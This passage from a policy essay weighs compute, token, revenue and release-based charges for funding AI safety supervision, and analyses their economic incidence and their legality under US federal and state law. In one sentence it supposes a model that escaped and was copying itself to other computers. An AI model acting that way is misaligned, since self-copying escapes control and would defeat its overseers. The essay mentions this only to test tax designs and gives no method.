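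Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation that produced synthetic training data. If two states answer differently, a developer could owe tax on the same model in one state but not the other. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but doesn't settle either question.

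A charge on computation also rewards efficiency, which doesn't necessarily make AI safer. American export rules limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that this led DeepSeek to find ways to match frontier models with far less computation. They regard this as a success because they want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. But it should concern anyone designing a safety tax, because more efficient methods also make dangerous capabilities cheaper to develop for everyone who learns them.

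A data tax is easier to calculate but follows risk less closely. According to Faivre and Cen, OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion tokens and Meta's Llama 3 on 15 trillion. At $1 per million tokens, OpenAI would have owed about $240,000 and Meta $15 million. But a small file of unpublished virus experiments could add more danger than a trillion words of novels, and the tax on it would be almost nothing.

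A tax on the amount of training data multiplied by the number of weights would spare small specialized systems, such as a program that detects skin cancer in photographs. But training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of data, so this would amount to a tax on computation that requires more paperwork. Data taxes make more sense as a way to compensate writers and artists whose work developers have used.

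### Tokens and calls

A tax on tokens rises with use, so it suits harms that also rise with use, such as fraud and spam. Under Irwin and colleagues' proposed token tax, the cloud company that runs a developer's model would check the token count and report the tax due. Without this check, the developer could under-report, because it can divide the same sentence into tokens in more than one valid way and because reasoning models produce hidden tokens that customers never see.

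The check has three stages. First, in a "black-box" audit, the cloud company compares the developer's count with its own records without looking inside the model. If it can't confirm the count, it charges a standard amount based on average use for that type of model. If that fails too, auditors do a "white-box" audit, examining how the model generates its text.

For example, a developer might report 600 billion tokens for a billion requests. If similar models use 1,000 tokens per request, the standard amount would be a trillion tokens. At $10 per million tokens and a 10 percent tax, the developer would owe $1 million instead of $600,000.

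Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so for now only the white-box audit would work, and it is the most intrusive stage because it exposes trade secrets. The cloud company is also a weak check on a developer in the same corporate group, as at Google. But because the proposed tax is a percentage of the price, officials could check much of it against ordinary invoices. They would need token counts mainly for subscriptions and free services, which have no price per token.

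The proposal also exempts AI services that one business sells to another, because economists generally prefer to tax only final consumption. A safety charge shouldn't include this exemption, since a criminal can do as much damage through a company's account as through a personal one.

A more basic objection is that any tax on use comes too late. Running a model is cheap compared with training it, so a tax on use discourages many small, useful tasks but does little to discourage training a dangerous model. A developer that trained such a model and never sold access to it would owe nothing, even if the model escaped. The tax also wouldn't stop a model that was already copying itself to other computers.

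Faivre and Cen also note that a token tax leaves training largely untaxed. They suggest taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use, and taxing the developer's own activity when the harm comes from building the model or is hard to reverse.

A fixed tax per call would even favor the most powerful models. At 1 cent a call, the tax would be 10 cents for a program that makes ten calls to a small model, but 1 cent for a program that gets the same result from a single call to a large model. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this.

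Officials could instead tax the computation that goes into each answer. But if a developer produced the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, as in an example from Irwin and colleagues, its tax would halve even though the answer would be just as useful to a customer or a criminal.

### Revenue, spending and releases

Revenue is the easiest base to audit and works better than profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on unusually high profits might suit the risks of very large models, but such a tax would currently raise nothing from those three companies.

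Revenue is a poor measure of risk, and a company can hide AI revenue inside other products. If it adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price from $20 to $30 a month, the AI revenue could be $10, all $30, or nothing if the company calls the assistant free. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing whatever a company advertises as AI. The company could avoid the tax by dropping the term "AI" from its advertisements, but it might lose customers.

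A House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee combines two tax bases, though its purpose is to fund jobs. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that major AI companies would owe 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise when unemployment exceeded 5 percent. The tax would be based on revenue unless the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company gave most of its tokens away and the law valued them at market prices.

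AI spending tracks risk somewhat better, because frontier models are expensive to build. The FRONTIER Act defines AI spending as the cost of developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The bill uses this total only to decide which developers it covers. Taxing the total would have a flaw, because a developer that hired more safety testers would owe more. At a rate of 1 percent, $100 million of extra security work would add $1 million in tax. Letting developers deduct security and evaluation would encourage them to relabel other spending, as a tax credit for safety research would.

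A flat fee per release can track risk closely if evaluators put each model in the right tier, but it also encourages developers to combine releases. If each release in the highest tier costs $10 million, a developer planning four a year would owe $40 million, but only $10 million if it released all the improvements together. The combined release would be a larger jump in capability and probably more dangerous. The law should therefore charge for significant new capabilities however the developer packages them. It should exempt security fixes so that developers have no reason to delay them.

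Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers will avoid looking for dangerous properties if finding them triggers regulation, which is another reason to have outside evaluators run the tests.

A release charge could also be a deposit. Bornstein and Bedi mention a version where the developer gets its money back with interest if the model causes no safety problems for a set time. This could work for frequent accidents. But if a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the government will return almost every deposit, including those from careless developers.

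### Charging the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier regulation should apply to large developers instead of particular models. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A drug doesn't usually change in this way after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time.

Many of the risks at an AI developer don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, for example if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make biological weapons. A charge on the company can fund supervision of all these risks.

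Ball and Ramakrishnan use $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending as an illustrative threshold. Legislators can track company budgets more easily than training methods, and a high threshold spares start-ups. But it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. A charge on total spending also doesn't fall when a developer withdraws a risky model, so it can't serve as a corrective tax.

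It therefore makes sense to charge for supervision per company, and for evaluations and advances in capability per model. A small company's model may need testing even if the company is exempt from the supervision fee.

### Private, free and distilled models

A model that only its developer uses has no customers, no billed tokens and no release. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The developer could earn billions and owe nothing under a tax on AI sales. A charge due when training ends would cover this model. The supervisor would also have some information about it, because the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

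When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers without paying anyone. Irwin and colleagues describe this as a core problem for a token tax. They recommend research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that reveals how companies use them. These measures would involve a lot of surveillance to collect a small charge.

A one-time charge before publication would be much simpler, and evaluators could test the model while the developer can still decide not to publish it. Faivre and Cen mention the option of exempting such models from taxes on profit-driven harms. A safety charge with that exemption would miss the releases that nobody can take back. If the developer is a university or a charity that can't afford the test, the public should pay for it.

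Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, creates another gap because the small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less computation. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 operations and the small one took 10^25, only the large one would cross the usual US threshold. The FRONTIER Act adds up the work that a developer does on an existing model, but it doesn't clearly cover a new model that was only trained on another model's answers.

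Counting the larger model's training operations again for every distilled copy would be excessive, because the law could then treat a hobbyist's model as a frontier model. If one company owns both models, a charge on the company already covers them. If an outsider distilled the model, evaluators should test what it can do rather than count the operations used to train it.

Companies can also move revenue or spending between affiliates. For example, a group might train models in one subsidiary and sell access through another that pays the first almost nothing for them. The FRONTIER Act limits this by combining affiliates' revenue and spending over 36 months. But the July text defines affiliates as companies connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes subsidiaries that the developer owns directly, which the drafters almost certainly didn't intend.

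Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a developer owes $5 million once its spending reaches $1 billion, raising its spending from $999 million to $1 billion costs it $6 million, including the fee. A better rule would charge 0.5 percent only on spending above $1 billion. A developer that spent $1.001 billion would then owe $5,000, and one that spent $2 billion would owe $5 million.

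Thresholds also need to change as technology does. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If models trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### How prices shift the burden

The company that sends money to the government may recover some of it by raising prices. Suppose several developers sell similar models for $10 per million tokens. If P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of tokens sold, in trillions, then customers buy:

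Q = 160 − 6P

Developers offer more tokens when they get to keep more money for each one:

Q = 10 × (P − tax)

Without a tax, the price is $10 per million tokens and customers buy 100 trillion tokens. A tax of $1.60 per million raises the price to $11 and reduces sales to 94 trillion. Customers pay $1 more, and developers keep $9.40, 60 cents less than before. So customers bear 62.5 percent of the tax, even though developers pay it to the government. The tax raises about $150 million.

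The burden falls mostly on whichever side has fewer alternatives. If customers could easily switch to untaxed models, their demand might be Q = 400 − 30P. The price without the tax would still be $10, but the tax would raise it only to $10.40, and developers would bear $1.20 of the $1.60 tax. A tax on one developer is therefore likely to fall mainly on that developer, but customers are likely to pay more of it if all developers are taxed.

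Digital companies may pass on less of a revenue tax to customers than other companies do. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains that they can earn extra revenue at little extra cost. If serving another customer costs nothing, a 3 percent revenue tax gives the company no reason to change its price. The company keeps 97 percent of its revenue whatever it charges, so the price that brings in the most before the tax also brings in the most after it.

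Running an AI model costs money, however. If a million tokens cost the developer $4 in electricity and computing, a 3 percent revenue tax has the same effect on the price it chooses as a rise in that cost to about $4.12. AI developers would therefore have more reason to raise prices than a company that sells advertisements beside search results.

### Evidence from digital services taxes

Several countries have taxed the local revenue of large online platforms, and the results give some idea of who would pay an AI tax. When Britain introduced a 2 percent tax, Amazon raised several of its fees for sellers by 2 percent, according to IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*. That increase recovers almost exactly the cost of the tax on those fees. Google also added surcharges, including 5 percent for customers in Austria, but eBay chose not to pass on the British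 tax.

Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax* notes that Amazon had announced a similar increase in France a year earlier. The Logic reported that the company added a 3 percent surcharge for sellers in Canada. Peter Moon, who sells health supplements through Amazon, thought the money could have paid for another employee.

These announcements don't show how much of the tax the companies avoided, since Amazon might have raised some fees anyway. In *Navigating the Amazon*, Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025) find that Amazon raised its fees by about half the amount of the tax on average, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. They conclude that large digital firms bear only a small part of the burden. But their average suggests that Amazon didn't recover the other half through its fees, so it may have absorbed more of the tax than they imply.

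In *Incidence of Platform Fees*, Tsai (2021) studied two earlier increases in Amazon's seller fees that were unrelated to taxes. Sellers passed only about 45 percent of the increases on to shoppers and absorbed the rest.

If AI worked the same way, developers might recover half of a $100 million tax from companies that build products on their models. If those companies recovered 45 percent of that half from their customers, the developers would bear $50 million, the companies $27.5 million and the customers $22.5 million. If the companies passed on all of it, their customers would bear $50 million. Online retail is an imperfect guide to AI, and these taxes and fees grew with each sale, unlike a fixed annual charge.

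Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax can succeed even if it raises prices, because higher prices can reduce the harmful activity. But they also worry about the effect on low-income people and on small companies that rely on other companies' models. A large token tax could price some of them out, while the developers' richest customers would hardly notice.

### Whether charges protect large developers

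Critics argue that charges make it harder for newcomers to compete, and some of the arithmetic supports them. The smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act counts as large could have about $17 million in annual revenue and spend about $333 million a year on AI. If its audits and evaluations cost $5 million a year, they would equal about 30 percent of its revenue. The same $5 million would be less than 0.002 percent of revenue for a developer with $300 billion in annual revenue.

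But $5 million is only 1.5 percent of what the smaller company spends on AI. Its investors are betting on future sales, so its spending is a better measure of what it can afford than its current revenue is.

Delay could hurt a newcomer much more than the fee would. If the law required an evaluation before release and all the qualified evaluators were busy for three months, the company would spend $83 million while it waited. A large developer could book evaluators years in advance and keep selling its existing models in the meantime. This is the critics' best point about competition, and a lower fee wouldn't shorten the wait. The supervisor should reserve some evaluators' time for new developers and publish the waiting times.

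The Food and Drug Administration waives the first application fee for small drug companies, and an AI law could do the same for small developers. It should waive only the payment, because a small developer's model may be as dangerous as a large one's. Faivre and Cen add that a tax can be easier for small firms than other kinds of regulation, since every company already files tax returns and few have specialists in AI rules.

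The design of a charge can harm competition more than its size does. A tax on renting computing power would fall on start-ups, but the largest developers could avoid it by building their own data centers. To prevent this, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing each unit of computing that a company uses, whether it rents or owns the machines.

Tradable allowances for computation could also favor established firms. In one system that Bornstein and Bedi describe, the government gives each company free allowances in proportion to its past use:

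allowances = reduction factor × past use

With a factor of 0.9, a developer that used 100 units in the past gets 90 allowances. A newcomer has no past use, so it gets none and has to buy them from its competitors. Basing the allowances on current output instead would avoid this.

### Whether charges drive development abroad

A developer is more likely to move if the charge is large and moving would avoid it. The table shows several charges for the developer with $60 billion in revenue in the earlier five-firm example, assuming that all of its revenue comes from selling AI to final customers and that its capital spending is $50 billion a year.

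| Charge | Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of a $20 million supervision fee | $3 million | 0.005% | 0.006% |
| Its share of a $100 million research levy | $15 million | 0.025% | 0.03% |
| Levy of 0.05% on capital spending for the AI Assessment Fund | $25 million | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| The House bill's 3% tax on AI revenue | $1.8 billion | 3% | 3.6% |
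| A 10% token tax | $6 billion | 10% | 12% |

No developer would move its data centers to another country to save $3 million a year, but it would at least consider moving them to save $1.8 billion. Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes lead innovative firms to relocate, but they cite research on personal and corporate tax rates, and those taxes cost companies and their employees far more than a supervision fee would.

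A developer can't avoid a token tax by moving, because the tax depends on where the customer is. A developer in Singapore would still owe Greek tax on its sales in Greece. A tax on a data center's electricity is much easier to avoid. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that used 100 megawatts all year would owe about $46 million, and its owner could avoid a similar bill on the next one by building it elsewhere.

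A charge on training can be just as easy to avoid if it applies only to training inside the country. The government can instead make payment a condition of selling the model there, wherever the developer trained it, much as New York does with its assessment.

This doesn't solve the problem in other countries' markets. An American developer that had paid a large charge on training would have to compete in Brazil with companies that had paid nothing. If it lost enough sales, the most capable models might eventually come from developers that American officials can't inspect. That would be a serious drawback of a large tax, and other governments might also retaliate. A fee of 0.005 percent of revenue is very unlikely to cost a developer enough sales to have this effect.

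### When no base follows risk closely

The best general argument against these charges is that the easiest things to count are poor measures of risk. A low rate would change nothing, while a high rate would encourage developers to reduce whatever is taxed rather than the risk. They might keep their best models in-house, train abroad or develop smaller models that use more computation per answer. Each response would make AI harder to supervise, so a badly designed safety tax could leave the public worse off than no tax.

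Lobbying could make this worse. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to push for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered and poorly organized. A company that has paid the tax may also come to see it as permission to take the risk.

Legislators might then raise the rate for reasons unrelated to safety. Once officials have a system for counting tokens, one line in a budget bill can raise the rate from 0.01 percent to 3 percent, and the Senate can pass some budget bills by a simple majority. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressives' plans to tax tokens and data centers' energy to spread the wealth of the AI boom.

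I find this argument convincing against a large safety tax on tokens, data or computation. It is much weaker against a supervision fee whose total can't exceed the supervisor's budget. The base of that fee only has to divide a small bill fairly, so it doesn't have to follow risk. A developer would also gain little by gaming the base, since the lawyers and accountants needed to rearrange a $60 billion business would probably cost more than the $3 million fee.

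## Checking legal authority in the United States

A court can strike down even a modest, well-designed charge if the body that imposed it had no power to do so. A drafter should first determine whether the charge is a tax or a fee, because that affects who may impose it and how many votes it needs. Legislatures have the power to tax, while agencies acting alone can usually charge only for what they provide to the payer. The drafter should then check whether the legislature has authorized the charge clearly enough, and whether any rule limits what the charge may be for or which companies it may single out.

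### What a federal agency can charge on its own

If the Commerce Department wanted developers to pay for CAISI without waiting for Congress, it would look to 31 U.S.C. 9701, a general statute that lets federal agencies charge for a "service or thing of value". Under the text in FindLaw's *Fees and charges for Government services and things of value*, each charge must be fair and based on the government's costs, the value to the recipient, the "public policy or interest served" and other relevant facts. That wording seems broad enough to cover the whole cost of supervising an industry.

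The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn. v. United States* (1974) limits a federal agency's authority to recover its costs through fees. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had estimated that regulating cable television would cost $1,145,400 a year. To recover this, it charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber, about half of 1 percent of a typical company's subscription income. Congressional committees had even told the agency that taxpayers shouldn't bear any of its costs.

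The Court sent the FCC back to reconsider the fee. It held that a fee pays for a benefit that other people don't share, such as permission to practice law or run a broadcasting station. A tax can be based on what the payer can afford, regardless of any benefit. The Court assumed that regulating cable also protected the public, so it said the companies shouldn't have to pay for all of it. The justices read the statute narrowly to avoid deciding whether Congress could give agencies an open-ended power to tax.

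In a companion case about energy companies, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the statute to specific charges for specific services. The Commerce Department could therefore probably charge for a test that a developer requested, but it couldn't make five developers share the cost of writing standards, reading incident reports and monitoring the industry.

Official advice on fees is similarly narrow. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, recommended in the 1980s that a service with a user fee should directly benefit the payer. ACUS's *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023) notes that the recommendation deliberately left out charges meant to raise revenue or change behavior.

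### What Congress can authorize

Congress can order the kind of charge that the FCC couldn't impose by itself. The best model for an AI supervision fee comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). Congress had told the Transportation Secretary to make pipeline companies pay for administering two safety laws. Mid-America paid $53,023.52 for the first year, or $6.41 for each of its 8,272 miles of pipe, and then sued. It argued that the fees were taxes, and that Congress must give an agency much stricter instructions than usual when letting it set a tax.

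The justices unanimously disagreed. If Congress wants companies to cover costs that don't directly benefit them, it has to make that clear, whether the payment is a tax or a fee. Once it has, the ordinary rules on delegating power apply.

The pipeline statute easily met those rules because it left the Secretary little freedom. He could charge only companies that the two safety laws covered, and could spend the money only on administering those laws. The fees had to bear a reasonable relationship to miles of pipe, the volume carried over those miles, or revenue. Their total couldn't exceed 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for the work. If Congress appropriated $20 million for an AI supervisor, the same ceiling would limit total fees to $21 million.

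The Transportation Department counted research and grants to the states among the costs of administering the pipeline laws. If Congress wants an AI supervisor's fee to cover research too, the statute should say so, because developers could otherwise dispute whether "administration" includes it.

Congress can also make an industry pay for benefits that go mostly to other people. Telephone carriers contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC sets a rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, and each carrier pays that percentage of its own revenue. The rate was 25.2 percent in early 2022. A $100 million research levy on the five developers in the earlier example would take 0.025 percent of their revenue, about a thousandth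 of the carriers' rate.

The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that Congress had unlawfully given away its power to tax, because the statute contains no rate or cap. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The majority asked only whether Congress had given the FCC an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy to pursue and limits on how it could do so. The statute requires the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" for the fund's programs, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. The statute also describes who should receive help and limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used.

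The majority refused to base its decision on whether the contributions were taxes or fees, calling the distinction a "morass". The OCC's charges on national banks, for example, look like fees because a bank must pay them to keep its charter, but also like taxes because bank supervision benefits everyone.

A research levy could follow the same model, but Congress should not tell the agency to collect whatever is "sufficient to make AI safe." Nobody knows how much that would cost, so the agency could justify almost any amount. Congress should list the kinds of research it wants, say who may receive grants, and set a yearly maximum. The three dissenting justices thought a tax needs a rate, or perhaps a cap, so a limit of $100 million would help protect the levy if their view later prevailed.

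The decision also affects who can run a pooled fund. A private nonprofit owned by an association of carriers manages the Universal Service Fund and proposes the figures that determine the carriers' payments. The Court accepted this because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for the rest. A nonprofit could therefore manage Koivula and Tlaie's proposed AI Assessment Fund, but if contributions became compulsory, a federal agency should have the final say on the amount.

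Congress has a lot of freedom to impose a corrective tax, which is meant to change behavior. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld as a tax the payment owed for not having health insurance, even though Congress had called it a penalty. But in 1922 the Court struck down a 10 percent tax on the yearly profits of businesses that employed children, because the tax worked as a punishment. A tax that rises gradually with a model's risk is more like the insurance payment. If Congress wants to take all of a developer's revenue for an unauthorized release, it should use its power over interstate commerce to ban the release and impose a fine.

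### Getting a charge through Congress

The Constitution's Origination Clause requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. The clause doesn't limit how much discretion Congress can then give an agency, as the Supreme Court explained in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). It also doesn't cover every bill that brings in money. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Court held that the clause didn't apply to a charge on convicted criminals because Congress had created the charge to support a fund for crime victims, not the government in general.

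On that reasoning, a supervision fee or a levy reserved for safety research could probably start in the Senate, while a token tax that went into general revenue would have to start in the House. Starting either kind of bill in the House avoids the dispute over where it must start, and the Senate can still amend it.

The Senate is the harder obstacle, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, which gives a tax an advantage over most other kinds of regulation. This advantage matters more after the midterms, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), enough for reconciliation but four short of ending a filibuster. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would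 take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

To use reconciliation, both houses first adopt a budget resolution that sets how much committees must change spending or revenue. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to some other policy. Keeping such a provision takes 60 votes.

A levy of $100 million a year and permanent authority to spend the money on research grants would probably pass this test. A rule requiring developers to let evaluators test a model before release probably wouldn't, even if developers had to pay for the tests, because the payment would be incidental to the rule. Congress could then fund evaluators without giving them the right to examine the models.

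The health insurance law is an example of this limit. In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to cut the payment for being uninsured to zero, but they left the legal requirement to have insurance in place. Congress might be able to encourage AI testing without requiring it by taxing large AI developers and giving a discount to those that pass an outside evaluation. But more detailed rules for evaluators would make it easier to object that the tax was an excuse for regulation.

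### How New York and California distinguish fees from taxes

Section 9701 applies only to federal agencies. States have their own power to tax, and their constitutions determine what their legislatures and departments can charge.

In New York, a regulatory fee covers the cost of a regulatory program, while a tax raises money for government more generally. The state's highest court applied this distinction in 1976, after the village of Roslyn Harbor billed a synagogue for what the village spent handling the synagogue's zoning application. The court rejected the open-ended bill and held that such fees must be reasonably necessary to carry out the program, and that the village should base them on reliable studies or statistics.

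The village had only an implied power to charge fees, but New York's legislature can authorize a charge expressly, and it can pass a tax by an ordinary majority. The state's constitution requires a tax law to state the tax and its purpose. A law that delegates the power to tax must also specify the type of tax and provide for its review. If the legislature wants a tax, it should therefore write the base and rate into the statute instead of leaving them to a department.

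California is much stricter. Since 1978 its legislature has needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to raise taxes, so companies that oppose a fee have good reason to argue that it is a tax. In *Sinclair Paint* (1997), a paint company challenged a fee that the legislature had passed by a simple majority. The state charged the fee to businesses that had contributed to lead pollution, and used the money to screen children for lead poisoning and provide follow-up care.

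The California Supreme Court upheld the lead fee. It reasoned that the state could make companies help repair the harm their products caused, as long as the total didn't exceed the program's reasonable cost and each company's share was fairly related to its responsibility. A legislature could have used this reasoning to defend a safety charge on AI developers, arguing that they create a danger and that research reduces it, much as screening reduces lead poisoning.

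California's voters largely ended that option with Proposition 26 in 2010. Every compulsory state charge is now a tax unless it fits one of a few exceptions. These include fines, payments for a specific privilege or service that goes directly to the payer, and charges for the reasonable cost of issuing licenses and conducting investigations, inspections and audits. No exception covers charges for repairing harm to the public, so a new version of the lead fee would probably need 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 27 in the 40-member Senate.

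The state also has to prove that an exempt charge is no larger than necessary, and that each payer's share fairly reflects the burden it places on the regulator or the benefit it receives. A formula based on revenue could fail the second requirement. In the earlier five-firm example, the largest developer would pay $15 million of a $20 million budget. If staff records showed that this developer took up only 30 percent of the supervisor's time, it would have a strong case for paying closer to $6 million. In California, the supervisor should therefore keep good time records and rely more on hourly billing than it would in New York.

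### Federal limits on state charges

The Supreme Court reads the Commerce Clause as limiting how states can tax or charge interstate businesses. A state can tax a company only if the company has a substantial connection to the state, and the tax must cover only a fair portion of the company's business. The tax also can't discriminate against interstate commerce, and it must be fairly related to what the state provides. Since 2018, sales alone can establish a substantial connection, so a developer with no office in New York could still owe a tax there.

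The requirement of a fair portion is harder to meet with a charge on worldwide revenue. Courts sometimes ask what would happen if every state adopted the same charge. Suppose each state charged developers $50 per $1 million of worldwide revenue. Two developers each earn $10 billion, but one sells only in New York and the other sells equal amounts in all 50 states.

| Revenue that each state counts | Developer that sells only in New York | Developer that sells in all 50 states |
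|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | $500,000 | $25 million |
| In-state only | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Dividing a state supervisor's bill among developers in proportion to worldwide revenue penalizes a company for doing business in more than one state. In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's flat taxes on trucks for a similar reason. In 2005 it upheld Michigan's flat fee of $100 a year for trucks that made local deliveries there, because the fee applied only to business within the state. An AI safety framework covers a developer's whole business, so a state supervisor can't rely on the Michigan case with much confidence. Dividing the bill in proportion to in-state revenue would be safer, even though worldwide revenue is easier to audit.

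The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and later made permanent, bars states from taxing internet access or imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if, for example, it applies to a service sold online but not to a similar service sold another way. The act doesn't restrict Congress, and its definition of a tax excludes fees for a specific privilege, service or benefit.

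If a state taxed subscriptions to online AI models but not the same models run on companies' own computers, developers could object that customers paid the tax only because they used the internet. Taxing both would weaken that objection. But a developer might still compare a chatbot that drafts contracts with an untaxed human lawyer, and it isn't clear how similar an offline service has to be for the comparison to count.

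A charge on a few developers can also raise free speech issues, because it may resemble a charge on a few publishers. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Each publisher's first $100,000 of supplies a year was exempt, so in 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and one of them paid about two thirds of the total. Although the state hadn't tried to censor anyone, the Court worried that a government able to single out a few publishers for a special tax could use it to punish critics.

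Whether an AI model's answers count as protected speech is still contested. If they do, a special tax on five developers would be vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if one of them paid three quarters of it. Fees that cover costs are safer. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a license fee for parades because the fee paid for administering the license and keeping order. In 1992 it struck down another parade fee because officials could vary the amount according to how hostile they expected the crowd to be. An AI supervisor should therefore publish its formula and hourly rates before it sends any bills.

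Maryland's tax on digital advertising faced several of these objections at once. The state passed the tax in 2021, with rates that rise from 2.5 to 10 percent with a company's worldwide revenue. The tax doesn't cover newspaper or billboard advertisements. In 2022 a state judge struck it down under the Commerce Clause, the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the First Amendment. Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling the next year because the companies challenging the tax hadn't first gone through the state's tax appeals process.

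A federal court normally couldn't block the tax either, because the Tax Injunction Act requires companies to challenge a state tax through the state's own system if that system offers an adequate remedy. In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a related rule that stopped companies from passing the tax on to customers as a separate item on the bill. But by then the tax was more than four years old, and no appeals court had decided whether it was lawful.

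While such a case is pending, a state that funds research with a similar tax can either spend the money and risk having to pay refunds from elsewhere in its budget, or hold the money and possibly leave researchers without funding for years. Developers can also sue over a fee, and may be able to challenge it in federal court sooner than a tax, but they have fewer grounds for winning.

### Applying the tests to three charges

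The table compares New York's assessment with two charges that a state could add.

| | New York's assessment | Fee for evaluating each release | Levy for general safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the payer gets | Permission to operate in the state | A test, and permission to release if the law requires one | Nothing that other people don't also get |
| What limits the total | The cost of administering the RAISE Act | The cost of the test | The legislature's choice |
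| Likely status | Fee | Fee | Tax |
| Votes for a similar charge in California | Simple majority, if the shares are fair | Simple majority, if the test is part of licensing or inspection | Two thirds |
| Main weakness | No formula in the statute | Repeated tests in different states | Few payers and no link to a service |

New York's assessment has the strongest legal case of the three because the State Senate's bill ties it both to the program's costs and to permission to operate in the state. Tying it to costs also helps defend it against a challenge under the Internet Tax Freedom Act and against the objection that it singles out publishers.

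The law's weak point is that it has no formula for calculating what developers owe. The Department of Financial Services should adopt one by regulation before it bills anyone, base it on in-state revenue, and keep records of what the work costs. If the department charged developers for an unrelated technology program, they could argue that the extra amount was a tax the legislature had never approved.

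An evaluation fee can be almost as strong because the payer and the service are easy to identify. A federal agency might be able to charge one under section 9701. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing fees under that statute, allowing the agency to recover the full cost of a service to an identifiable company even though the public also benefited.

That reasoning works best if a developer needs the evaluation to get a license. CAISI's current tests are voluntary, so the Commerce Department would need clear authority from Congress to bill developers for them.

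Repeated evaluations are a bigger problem at the state level. At the earlier estimate of $350,000 for one model, separate evaluations by all 50 states would cost $17.5 million and might produce 50 very similar reports. A developer could argue that this burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps any one state. States should accept one another's tests and charge only for additional work. If a state requires approval before a developer can publish a model, the developer may also challenge that requirement on free-speech grounds, however small the fee.

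The research levy looks most like a tax because the payment isn't tied to any service or regulatory work. The payer gets no license and causes no measurable part of the research cost, and developers that never paid could also use the published results. The total depends on how much research legislators want, not on what the state must spend to supervise that developer.

A federal agency couldn't impose such a levy under section 9701 either, because the U.S. Supreme Court, in the companion case to the cable decision, barred agencies from charging for services that mainly help the public.

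Calling the levy a fee would invite a lawsuit that the state could easily lose. The statute should call the levy a tax, set out its base, rate and purpose, count only in-state revenue, and treat online and offline models alike. A broader tax on all large companies would be safer still under the free-speech cases, but AI developers would then pay only part of the cost.

Congress is in a better position than the states to fund general research this way. The Internet Tax Freedom Act doesn't apply to Congress, and a single national levy avoids the problem of 50 states taxing the same revenue, but the free-speech objection would remain. A state that wants research soon could instead use its supervision fee for a narrower project, such as better tests for the incidents that developers must already report.

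### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

A valid state charge could still end if Congress overrode the state law authorizing it. So far the federal government has relied mainly on lawsuits, funding conditions and pressure to counter state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts of the past year was a statute.

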